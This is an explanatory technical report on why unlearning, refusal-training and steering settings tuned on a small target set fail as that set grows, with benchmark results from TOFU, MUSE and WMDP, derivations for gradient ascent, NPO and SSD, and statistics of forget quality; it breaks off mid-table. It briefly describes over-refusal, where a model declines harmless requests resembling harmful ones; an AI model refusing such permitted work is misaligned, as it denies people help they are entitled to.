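# How unlearning, refusal and steering settings fail when the amount of targeted data changes

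## What is tuned, and what it means for the target set to change size

A large language model learns from more text than its developers can read, and it picks up things they don't want, such as private facts, copyrighted passages, knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and a willingness to assist with fraud. Retraining the model without that material would solve the problem, but it is too expensive to do every time a problem is found. Developers therefore work on the finished model. Machine unlearning trains it a little further so that it behaves as if it had never learned the material. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests. Activation steering alters the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights.

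The *target set* of such an intervention consists of the examples, facts, requests or behaviours it should remove or suppress. An *operating point* is one combination of the intervention's settings (hyperparameters), such as the size of a training step or the strength of a steering signal. Developers usually choose the operating point on a small benchmark with a fixed amount of targeted data. The same settings may not work when the real target set is larger than the benchmark's, or when it grows as more requests arrive.

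*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports a case where settings that worked for a small target set failed for larger ones. A one-billion-parameter Llama that had memorised facts about invented authors was made to forget 40, 200 or 400 question-answer pairs. The established methods used their default settings at every size. The simplest of these, gradient ascent, ran with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 32 pairs per update and ten passes (epochs) over the data. After it was used to remove 40 pairs, the model scored 0.596 for general ability, against 0.597 for a model retrained without those pairs. The score fell to 0.008 with 200 pairs and to zero with 400.

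A developer who had checked these settings only on the 40 pairs would have seen an undamaged model. The only warning sign would have been too little forgetting, since the model still gave the "forgotten" answers an average probability of 0.48, compared with 0.17 for the retrained model. The same settings therefore removed too little from the small set and wrecked the model on the large one. This is partly because the larger set meant more training, even though the number of epochs stayed the same. Ten passes over 40 pairs in batches of 32 make at most 20 updates to the weights, while ten passes over 400 pairs make about 125. The breaking point also depends on the model, since on a three-billion-parameter Llama the same settings gave 0.668, 0.481 and zero.

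Reusing settings like this is common practice. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) compares a new method with eleven older ones at the same three sizes, leaving all eleven at their default settings. The new method's training budget was chosen once, on the 200-pair set with one model, and then kept fixed everywhere. This is a defensible way to compare methods, because no method gets special treatment at any size, but it shows little about how well a method could do at a given size if tuned for that size.

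### Unlearning and its settings

An unlearning algorithm receives the target set as data, the *forget set*, and usually a *retain set* as well: data on which the model should go on behaving as before. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the usual training objective as a sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

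Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, which training changes to lower $L$. The forget term falls as the model forgets the forget set, and the retain term rises when the model does worse on the retain set. The *retain weight* $\lambda$ sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term. If $\lambda$ is too low, forgetting damages everything else, and if it is too high, the model hardly forgets. The developer also has to choose the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and any constants in the forget term.

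Most well-known methods differ in the forget term. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the forget set less likely. In its plain form, it has no retain term. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, was introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). It lowers the probability of each forget-set answer relative to a frozen copy of the original model, with a push that fades once the model has forgotten that answer. A constant $\beta$ controls the fading, and *TULIP* (2026) notes that NPO becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero. SimNPO is a simplified NPO that drops the frozen copy and divides by the length of the answer.

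RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. At a chosen layer, it trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to a random vector, while retain-set text produces the same activations as before. Its extra settings are the layer and the size of the random vector.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues obtained these scores with the one-billion-parameter model. *Model utility* measures the abilities the model should have kept, so higher is better. The answer probability should fall to about the retrained model's level.

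| Method | Model utility at 40 / 200 / 400 pairs | Probability of forget-set answers at 40 / 200 / 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the pairs | 0.597 / 0.599 / 0.591 | 0.166 / 0.127 / 0.116 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.596 / 0.008 / 0.000 | 0.477 / 0.003 / 0.000 |
| GradDiff | 0.581 / 0.453 / 0.435 | 0.421 / 0.073 / 0.047 |
| NPO | 0.596 / 0.454 / 0.393 | 0.474 / 0.245 / 0.213 |
| SimNPO | 0.594 / 0.596 / 0.597 | 0.858 / 0.848 / 0.842 |
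| RMU | 0.557 / 0.546 / 0.572 | 0.414 / 0.369 / 0.106 |

An operating point can fail in two directions, and the table shows both. *Collapse* is a loss of general ability so severe that the model's output is useless. Zhang and colleagues, who named it, found that gradient ascent quickly drove utility to zero, after which the model produced gibberish. NPO's loss in the table was smaller, about a third of its utility between 40 and 400 pairs. *Under-forgetting* means that the targeted material remains available. SimNPO kept its utility at every size because it removed almost nothing.

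SimNPO can work when tuned, and its failure in the table came from its settings. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods in *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework that bundles unlearning methods and tests. They gave each method 27 tuning trials on the same invented authors, with a Llama of the same size. Tuned SimNPO lost no utility and scored 0.32 for forgetting, compared with 0.31 for a model that had never seen the forget set. The trials used values of 3.5 and 4.5 for SimNPO's $\beta$, while the table used the default of 0.7. RMU's default is 80 updates, however large the forget set, which may be part of why its utility stayed nearly level.

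Unlearning can also overshoot while leaving the model usable. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that if unlearning makes a passage abnormally improbable, even compared with text the model has never seen, an outsider can infer that the passage was once in the training data. For a privacy request, that counts as a failure.

### Refusal training and steering

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on requests it should decline, each paired with a refusal, and mixes in harmless requests with helpful answers. The settings are the learning rate, the number of epochs, the number of refusal examples, their proportion in the mixture, and sometimes a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With too little training, the model still answers harmful requests. Too much training, or too few harmless examples, causes *over-refusal*, in which the model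 declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a stuck computer process.

Refusal training and unlearning overlap. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried an unlearning method that trains the model to answer forget-set questions with one of a hundred versions of "I don't know", alongside a retain term. This has the same form as refusal training, applied to facts. Ren and colleagues class both this method and RMU as suppression, meaning that the model may still hold the knowledge but does not show it in its output. They think output-level control may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, but that data-protection law may require actual removal.

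Steering needs no further training of the model. The developer typically runs the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that do not, then takes the difference between the average activations at some layer. This difference is the *steering vector* $v$. While the model runs, the activation $h$ at that layer becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and its sign determines whether the behaviour grows stronger or weaker. The developer chooses the layer, the strength, the positions in the text at which to add the vector, and the examples from which to compute it. Too low a strength leaves the behaviour in place, and too high a strength makes the output incoherent. A larger target set can mean more examples of one behaviour, which change the estimate of $v$, or more behaviours, which require either several vectors applied at once or one vector for all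 of them.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Most of what researchers know about the effect of target set size comes from two unlearning benchmarks. TOFU, the source of the invented authors, contains 200 of them, with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Because the authors do not exist, a model's only information about them comes from the fine-tuning that precedes the experiment, and researchers can train a reference model without the forget set using little compute. The three standard forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors, which gives 40, 200 and 400 pairs, or 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. The rest is the retain set.

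TOFU's model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each on the remaining invented authors, real authors and facts about the world. One score near zero is enough to bring the mean close to zero, so a utility of 0.008 means that at least one score has collapsed, but not necessarily all nine. The companion measure, *forget quality*, is the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with the reference model.

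Maini and colleagues also required the compute used for unlearning to grow in proportion to the size of the forget set. Training for a fixed number of epochs fits this rule, so the number of weight updates rises with the size of the set by design. In their own experiments, on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, they used five epochs and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for every set. Utility held up when the models forgot 1% of the authors but dropped sharply at 5% and 10%. The collapse in the 2026 results therefore repeats, on newer models, a finding that dates from the benchmark's introduction.

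MUSE uses real text. In its News part, a model must forget 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles (a token is a word or piece of a word). In its Books part, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels (1.1 million tokens) but keep what it knows from a fan encyclopaedia about them. All of TOFU comes to about 0.15 million tokens. MUSE's scalability test enlarges the News forget set in stages from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Its sustainability test splits the 3.3 million tokens into four equal parts and removes them one after another from the same model.

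Training stopped at the first epoch in which the model did worse on the retain set than a retrained model would, or after ten epochs if that never happened. Under this rule, one version of NPO ran for ten epochs on News but four on Books, even though the two corpora are similar in length. The rule requires a retrained model, which a developer with a real model cannot afford to train.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, along with text corpora for unlearning. The questions are for testing, so their number is not the size of the forget set. WMDP also differs from the others because researchers don't plant the knowledge. They start from an off-the-shelf model that learned it from unknown parts of its training data, so they have no exact list of what to remove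 and no retrained model to compare with. WMDP also lacks a series of forget sets of increasing size like TOFU's.

### Four ways for a target set to grow

Suppose a developer has tuned an unlearning method on 40 questions about two people. The job might then grow to 800 questions about forty people, or to 400 questions about the same two. It might expand to include quite different things, such as a chemical synthesis route and a habit of flattering the user. Or two more people might ask for removal every month. People describe all of these as a larger target set, but each case puts different demands on the settings and needs its own evidence.

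**More material to remove.** TOFU's three forget sets and MUSE's scalability test vary how much a model must forget. Forgetting more usually lowers utility, and not only in text models. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) raised the share of people that a vision-language model had to forget from 5% to 20%, and found better forgetting and lower utility with every method tried. Even in these tests, size is not the only thing that changes. As TOFU's forget set grows, its retain set shrinks from 3,960 pairs to 3,600, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that the share of vocabulary the two sets have in common rises from 3.5% to 13% to 22%. This is partly because a longer text contains more words, but it still means that *entanglement*, the degree to which targeted and retained material share content or internal representations, may be rising along with size.

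Success on one benchmark also doesn't carry over to another. PDU, a method that adjusts its retain weight during training, preserved model utility at all three forget-set sizes on TOFU. But on MUSE News, its combined score for forgetting and retention fell from 0.577 to 0.005 when the forget set was four times the standard size.

**More examples of the same target** describe it more fully without changing what has to be removed, and this can simply improve results. *RapidUn* (2025) varied the number of forget examples from 10 to 80, with the retain data fixed at 120 examples and every other setting unchanged. It measured how often a trigger still set off an unwanted response, including triggers absent from the forget examples, and all the methods improved as examples were added. TOFU always supplies 20 pairs per author, so it can't test this effect, and its results are not a reason to avoid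 collecting more examples of a single hazard.

A target set can grow by adding distinct topics or behaviours, and settings that suit one topic may not suit the next, regardless of the number of examples. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tuned ten methods on a single topic, the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and then applied them to several topics, both together and in sequence. This directly tests whether settings tuned on one topic work on others, but the main results are averages over topics, which can hide a topic on which the settings failed. TOFU is only partly informative because the authors in its dataset are distinct people, but the questions about them all follow one template.

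**Sequential removals.** When requests are handled one after another, each removal starts from a model that earlier removals have already altered. Developers cannot always avoid this by handling requests together. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under a law that allows 30 days for each request. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) split the removal of TOFU's 200-pair set into five requests of 40 pairs each. Gradient ascent had removed 40 pairs without visible harm in the opening example, but it collapsed over the five requests.

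## Why the right setting depends on size

Simple arithmetic explains why the larger forget sets in the opening example meant more training. With $n$ examples in the forget set, batches of $B$ examples and $E$ epochs, the number of weight updates is

$$T \approx \frac{E\,n}{B}$$

For TOFU's three forget sets, ten epochs in batches of 32 make about 12, 62 and 125 updates, or 20, 70 and 130 if the incomplete batch at the end of each epoch counts as one. If a developer fixes the number of updates $T$ instead, the model trains on each example fewer times as the set grows. Raising the batch size $B$ in proportion to the set size $n$ keeps both $T$ and the number of epochs $E$ constant, but each update then averages over more examples, which changes its direction. At least one of $E$, $T$ and $B$ has to change with $n$, and each affects forgetting and damage differently.

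### Why AdamW makes the number of updates matter

Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so a larger loss can produce a larger step. Zhang and colleagues used a different optimiser, AdamW, in all their TOFU experiments. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of its square. Apart from a small correction called weight decay, it changes the weight by about

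$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 100, and the update stays the same. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by roughly $\eta$ at every update, whether the loss is large or small.

This limits how far training can move a weight to roughly the sum of the learning rates over all updates. In the TOFU experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the learning rate rose to $10^{-5}$ during the first epoch and fell back over the other nine, so it averaged about half its peak. A weight whose gradient kept the same sign could then move by about $0.6 \times 10^{-4}$ with 40 pairs, $3 \times 10^{-4}$ with 200 and $6 \times 10^{-4}$ with 400. It would move much less if the sign kept changing.

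Under AdamW, the retain weight $\lambda$ in effect divides a fixed amount of movement between forgetting and protecting the retain set. Scaling the whole loss has no effect, but raising $\lambda$ alone shifts the update towards protecting the retain set. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 5 for NPO on the 400-pair set, model utility rose throughout. Forget quality improved up to a weight of 2 and then fell, possibly because the forgetting term had become too small a part of the update. They used a weight of 5 to forget half of TOFU and 12 to forget 90% of it. The retain set shrank as the forget set grew, so these values don't isolate the effect of size, but they show that a good retain weight for one split may not be good for another.

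More updates do harm only if the training objective keeps changing the model. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) trained a model towards a fixed target, its own original output probabilities with the memorised words removed. Once the model reached that target, its utility stayed within 0.02 over tens of thousands of further updates. Gradient ascent has no such target, and on TOFU's 40-pair set its forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then dropped sharply.

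### How far gradient ascent and NPO move a model

Zhang and colleagues proved how fast the two methods move a very simple model, a logistic classifier. It gives each example $x$ a score $\langle x, \theta\rangle$, the inner product of the example with the weights, and turns the score into a probability for one of two labels. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights and $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ updates. The theorem concerns the combined change in the scores of the $n$ forget examples:

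$$D_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle x_i,\, \theta_t - \theta_0\rangle^2}$$

For gradient ascent, $D_t$ grows linearly with the number of updates:

$$C_1\,\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; D_t \;\le\; C_2\,\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For NPO, it grows logarithmically:

$$C_3\sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(1 + C_4\frac{\eta t}{n}\right) \;\le\; D_t \;\le\; C_3\sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(1 + C_5\frac{\eta t}{n}\right)$$

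The constants depend on the lengths of the examples, the starting weights and, for NPO, $\beta$, but not on $n$ or $t$.

The proof assumes that each update is a step of plain gradient descent on the whole forget set, with a learning rate of at most 1 for NPO. There must be no more examples than dimensions, and no example can be a linear combination of the others. The lengths of the examples must lie between fixed limits, and the starting weights must not be too large. The examples must also be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is at most $C_0/n$ for some constant $C_0$, so that changing the score of one example hardly affects the others.

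The difference between the two methods comes from how hard they push on an example that the model has already forgotten. In gradient ascent, the push on an example is proportional to one minus the probability of its label. As that probability falls to zero, the push rises to its maximum and stays there. NPO multiplies the push by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

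where $\pi_\theta$ is the label's current probability and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the original model. $W$ starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the model forgets. The probability falls roughly exponentially as the score moves, so the push does too, and a movement that slows exponentially with the distance covered grows as a logarithm of time.

The theorem treats $t$ and $n$ as separate quantities, but if a developer fixes the number of epochs $E$, then $t = En/B$. Substituting this into the theorem gives the last two rows below, which leave out constants and are not part of the theorem itself.

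| Method and what is held fixed | Shift per example | Combined shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, fixed updates | $\eta t/n$ | $\eta t/\sqrt{n}$ |
| NPO, fixed updates | $\log(1 + \eta t/n)$ | $\sqrt{n}\,\log(1 + \eta t/n)$ |
| Gradient ascent, fixed epochs | $\eta E/B$ | $\sqrt{n}\,\eta E/B$ |
| NPO, fixed epochs | $\log(1 + \eta E/B)$ | $\sqrt{n}\,\log(1 + \eta E/B)$ |

The substitution applies a result about full-batch updates to training in small batches, but adding up the updates directly gives the same answer for gradient ascent. Each example appears once per epoch, in a batch where its gradient has weight $1/B$. After $E$ epochs, its gradient has been applied with a total weight of about $\eta E/B$, however many other examples there are.

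With a fixed number of epochs, the shift per example stays constant and the combined shift grows as $\sqrt{n}$ under both methods, so going from 40 pairs to 400 multiplies the combined shift by about 3.2. Doubling the number of epochs doubles the shift under gradient ascent, while under NPO it adds at most a fixed amount per example. NPO doesn't similarly limit the effect of a larger set, because each new example starts out unforgotten and gets a full-strength update.

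$D_t$ measures changes to the forget examples only, and the retain set does not appear in the theorem, so the link to damage is indirect. Suppose a retained example overlaps slightly with each forget example, positively with some and negatively with others. The pushes it receives partly cancel, and their sum typically grows as $\sqrt{n}$. In that case, the combined shift is a fair guide to the damage.

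Fixing the number of updates causes the opposite failure, under-forgetting, because the shift per example shrinks as the set grows. RMU was an exception in the results of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues. With its default of 80 updates, it forgot the 400-pair set more thoroughly than the 40-pair set. The theorem doesn't cover RMU, whose forget examples all share one random target. These examples probably reinforce one another, which the near-orthogonality assumption rules out.

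### Examples that share features

Gradient ascent also departs from the theorem, which predicts that with a fixed number of epochs, each example is forgotten to the same degree at every set size. In the results of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, it removed too little of the 40-pair set and almost all of the 200-pair set. This is probably because text examples share a lot, such as TOFU's question template and ordinary English grammar. The theorem permits an overlap of only $C_0/n$, which shrinks as the set grows.

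A small calculation shows what happens when the overlap does not shrink. Let every forget example have length 1 and the same small inner product $s$ with every other, and let a retained example overlap with each of them by $s$ as well. Suppose gradient ascent, without a retain term, has applied a push of size $a$ for each forget example. The scores then shift by

$$\text{forget example: } a\,[1 + (n-1)s] \qquad\qquad \text{retained example: } a\,n\,s$$

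With an overlap of only 0.01, forget examples shift by $1.4a$ in a set of 40, $3a$ in a set of 200 and $5a$ in a set of 400, while the retained example shifts by $0.4a$, $2a$ and $4a$. From 40 to 400 examples, the unintended change grows tenfold, in proportion to $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, but the gap between forget and retained examples stays at $a$. Settings that are selective at 40 examples are therefore almost indiscriminate at 400. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a single value of $s$ for TOFU, but the pattern fits the results of gradient ascent on that benchmark.

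NPO handles this kind of overlap better. It pushes less on an example whose probability has already fallen, even when pushes on other examples caused the fall. Because the push weakens in this way, the same calculation gives a shift per example that grows only as the logarithm of $n$, for both forget and retained examples. This may be part of why NPO lost less utility than gradient ascent as TOFU's forget set grew.

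Shared features also complicate raising the batch size with $n$ to keep the number of updates constant. Averaging over a batch preserves the part its examples share but shrinks the parts specific to each example, because they point in different directions. AdamW then scales the average back up. In the example above, the shared part makes up 1% of an update's squared length with one example per batch and about 24% with 32.

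Hu and colleagues found some support for this when they unlearned TOFU's 400-pair set with batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 20 and 40. Smaller batches kept utility steadier throughout training, even though a batch size of 1 means 400 updates per epoch. They think large batches alter representations that the forget examples share, which damages the model in general. They didn't measure those representations, and their method is not gradient ascent, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. The model also forgot more slowly with large batches. On MUSE News, batches of 1 or 2 brought a measure of privacy leakage close to a retrained model's, while a batch size of 32 barely changed it in the same running time.

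The theorem and these extensions indicate which way a language model's setting is likely to fail as $n$ grows. They don't give the size at which it will fail, because the model's internal features change during training, every answer contains many tokens, and the constants are unknown. Zhang and colleagues reported that the best time to stop gradient ascent on TOFU varied from case to case with no discernible pattern, which is one reason developers use stopping rules based on measured damage.

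### Cutoffs and percentages

Some methods edit weights directly instead of training, so they have no epochs to count. Their results can still depend strongly on the size of the forget set. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, introduced an influential example for image classifiers, known as SSD. It first estimates how important each weight is to a set of images, by averaging the squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight. Let $F_i$ be the importance of weight $i$ to the forget set and $A_i$ its importance to the whole training set. SSD applies the rule

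$$\theta_i \;\leftarrow\; \theta_i \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{k A_i}{F_i},\, 1\right) \quad \text{if } F_i > c\,A_i$$

and leaves all other weights alone. With a cutoff $c$ of 10 and $k = 1$, a weight that is 20 times as important to the forget set as to the training data shrinks to a twentieth of its value, while a weight with a ratio of 9 stays as it was. Foster and colleagues used cutoffs between 5 and 50. In one test, removing one of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image collection changed 1.7% of the weights.

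The developer chooses the cutoff, but the number of weights above it depends on the data. With few forget images, $F_i$ is a noisy average, and one unusual image can lift many weights over the cutoff. *UnAct* (Abdul Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule does not limit how many weights this affects, and reports that SSD ruined networks when it had only a few images.

A large forget set causes the opposite problem, as a short derivation shows. If the forget set has $n$ of the $N$ training images, it contributes a share $n/N$ of the average that makes up $A_i$. So $A_i$ is at least $(n/N)F_i$, and

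$$\frac{F_i}{A_i} \le \frac{N}{n}$$

If a class makes up 10% of the training data, the ratio can't exceed 10, so a cutoff of 12 would select no weights. This limit is exact when importance is computed for each image and then averaged, but approximate in implementations that average gradients over a batch before squaring them.

The cutoffs that worked best for Abdul Muizz and colleagues fit this limit well. They removed one class at a time from three versions of the CIFAR images:

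| Dataset | Share of training images in one class | Highest possible ratio | Best cutoff found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10 | 8 |
| CIFAR-20 | 5% | 20 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 100 | 50 |

On CIFAR-10, every cutoff of 12 or more left the model about as far from a retrained one as it had been before the edit. Abdul Muizz and colleagues conclude that an importance ratio means different things on different models. The limit suggests a more specific reason: the ratio's meaning depends on the share of the training data being removed. When they used SSD with a cutoff of 8 to remove five CIFAR-10 classes at once, the model still recognised those classes 93.3% of the time. The limit explains this result too, because five classes are half the data and the ratio therefore can't exceed 2.

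The limit comes from a shortcut in SSD, which compares the forget set with the whole training set instead of the retained data. This saves the developer from recomputing the retained data's importance for every request. Foster and colleagues reasoned that the training set and the retained data are almost the same when the forget set is small. They also noted that experiments typically forget no more than 5–10% of the data, and left larger removals for future work. At a fixed cutoff, a larger target set therefore tends to make SSD too weak, whereas at a fixed number of epochs it tends to make gradient ascent too strong.

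Choosing units by rank avoids the uncertainty about the size of the edit. UnAct, a method by Abdul Muizz and colleagues, runs the forget images through the network, ranks the units in its late layers by how strongly they respond, and weakens a fixed top percentage. It then repeats the process. One setting weakens the top 1% in each of 20 rounds. In a layer of 512 units, this means 6 units per round and at most 120 in total, or 23% of the layer, whether the developer supplies one image or 5,000. Noisy scores can still make it choose the wrong units, but the total stays within this limit.

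A bounded edit may also remove too little. After UnAct processed the same five-class request, the model still recognised the classes 84.3% of the time, only a little better than with SSD. Abdul Muizz and colleagues had designed and tuned UnAct for one class per request. A fixed percentage protects the model when the forget set is small and the estimates are poor, but someone still has to raise it when there is more to remove.

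All of this evidence comes from image classifiers with a fixed list of classes, which language models don't have. The distinction between cutoffs and percentages still applies to any method that selects which parts of a language model to edit, but the effect of a percentage depends on what it is a percentage of. SHRED selects the least predictable half of the words in each forget passage, because names, dates and other specific information tend to be there. That is a fixed share of the data, so doubling the number of passages doubles the number of words to unlearn, with no limit on how much the weights change.

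### Formal limits on deletion

Theorists have also studied how much any algorithm could delete, whatever its settings. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, defined the *deletion capacity* of a learning and unlearning algorithm as the largest number of training examples it can delete while meeting two conditions. Its output must remain statistically close to what it would produce after retraining without those examples, and its error on new data must stay within a fixed tolerance of the best possible. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, they gave an algorithm with a capacity of order $N/d^{1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ the number of weights.

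They compared this with differential privacy, a way of training that adds noise so that no single example has much influence. It guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A model trained this way hardly needs to unlearn a single example, because it is already close to a model trained without it. In general, though, this approach ensures a capacity of order only $N/\sqrt{d}$. With a million examples and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples, compared with 100,000 for the first method.

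Differential privacy covers fewer deletions because its guarantee weakens quickly for groups. If one example can change a probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, then $n$ examples can change it by a factor of up to $e^{n\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 1.1 for one example, about 55 for 40 examples and more than $10^{17}$ for 400, which is effectively no guarantee. To protect 400 examples as strongly as one, a developer would have to train with an $\varepsilon$ 400 times smaller, which requires much more noise. These factors are worst cases, so a weak guarantee does not prove that the model still reveals the group's data.

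Group privacy applies to any language model trained with differential privacy. The capacity of $N/d^{1/4}$ does not carry over, because a language model's loss isn't convex, so substituting the model's billions of weights for $d$ would not give a safe number of deletions.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) showed in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that unlearning algorithms given only the trained model and the examples to forget cannot always match retraining, because different datasets can produce the same model. For example, a learner that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen will store 3 whether it was trained on 3, 5 and 90 or on 3, 80 and 90. If it were retrained without 3, it would store 5 in the first case and 80 in the second. The unlearning algorithm has the same information in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

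Their theorem turns this into a bound. Take $K$ datasets that give the same model but clearly different models after the same deletion. Let $u$ be the probability that the unlearning algorithm, when asked to delete nothing, nevertheless moves the model more than a chosen distance, which must be less than half the gap between the retrained models. In the simplest case, where training involves no randomness, one part of the bound is

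$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; -\log u \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\log\frac{K}{K-1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the results of unlearning may differ from those of retraining, measured by a statistical distance called Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$. The more reliably the algorithm leaves a model unchanged when there is nothing to delete, the smaller $u$ is and the larger $\varepsilon$ must be, which means a weaker guarantee. With two datasets, $\alpha = 2$ and $u = 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.2.

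A learner could avoid the problem by storing more about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculated that, for some learners, the extra storage needed grows with the number of deletions. With the smallest-positive-example learner, the smallest example left after one deletion may be the original second smallest, after two deletions the original third smallest, and so on. If the ordinary model holds $b$ bits of information about its training data, a model that supports up to $n$ deletions needs on the order of $nb$ bits. With 10 bits in the ordinary model, near-exact unlearning would take roughly 400 bits for 40 deletions and 4,000 for 400. The result requires the training set to be at least twice as large as the number of deletions.

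Some learners fail at the first deletion, so the amount of data to delete is not the only obstacle. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear model, returns the same all-zero answer for every dataset in one family. That answer holds no information about which dataset produced it, but supporting even a single deletion would require an amount of information that grows with the size of the training set.

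Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term count as forget-only under these results because they too use only the model and the forget set. But Radić and colleagues proved their bounds for simple learners and have not calculated them for modern architectures. Large language models memorise a good deal of their training data, and it is an open question whether an unlearning algorithm could use what they memorise. The bounds also apply to unlearning that must match a retrained model. Radić and colleagues leave open whether a weaker kind of forgetting, which may be enough for dangerous knowledge, could succeed with much less stored information.

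## How the usual scores themselves change with sample size

The theory gives the direction in which settings are likely to fail as a forget set grows. Researchers test this by comparing scores from small and large sets, which only works if a score means the same thing at every size. TOFU's forget quality doesn't, because it is a p-value and so depends on the number of questions in the test as well as on how much the models differ.

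### From the truth ratio to a p-value

For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the correct answer and write five false ones in the same form. One question asks what genre an invented author called Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrased answer names historical fiction, and a false one names romance. The *truth ratio* compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two kinds of answer:

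$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(w_j \mid q)^{1/|w_j|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is the paraphrased correct answer, $w_1$ to $w_5$ are the false answers, and $|\cdot|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep long answers from scoring as improbable just because of their length. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact original wording.

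A model that has learned about the author favours the correct answer, so its ratio is low. In tests of a steering method, *Nullify* (2026) found that the ratios bunched at about 0.57 for a model trained on all the authors and centred on about 0.9 for a model retrained without the forget set.

Computing $R$ for all $n$ forget-set questions, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one, gives two lists of $n$ numbers. For any value $x$, let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are no larger than $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two curves:

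$$D = \max_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|$$

With 40 questions, a gap of 0.2 means that at some value of $x$, one model has eight more questions below it than the other. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists were random samples from the same distribution. Applied to two lists of equal length, the formula of Maini and colleagues becomes

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), whose method adjusts a model's output probabilities with a small classifier, writes forget quality in this form, with the size of the forget set in the exponent. The approximation is good when $p$ is small but needs further terms when $p$ is near 1.

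A p-value above 0.05 conventionally counts as successful forgetting. A high p-value means the test found no clear difference between the models, which can happen because they are alike or because there are too few questions to tell them apart. It doesn't measure confidence that the two distributions are the same, although Maini and colleagues describe it that way.

### One gap, several verdicts

The formula shows how the verdict on a fixed gap changes with the number of questions:

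| Questions per model | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Gap at which p reaches 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.00001 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A method that leaves a gap of 0.2 at every size would pass comfortably on TOFU's smallest forget set and fail badly on the other two. Capping the number of test questions also affects the score. Testing only 300 of the 400 questions in the largest set would raise the same model's p-value more than fiftyfold.

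Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. Their method, GUARD-IT, steers the model's activations whenever a question resembles the forget set. Its forget quality on a one-billion-parameter Llama fell from 0.77 with 40 questions to 0.0014 with 200. They attribute the drop to unlearning being harder on the larger set and to the test having more statistical power.

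Readers can separate these two effects using published scores. With $n$ questions, the gap must be a multiple of $1/n$, so a reader can calculate the gap from the p-value. The next table gives these gaps, assuming that each evaluation used every forget-set question. It includes a control from Turani and colleagues, which adds an instruction to refuse whenever a question resembles the forget set.

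| Method | Questions | Reported p-value | Calculated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
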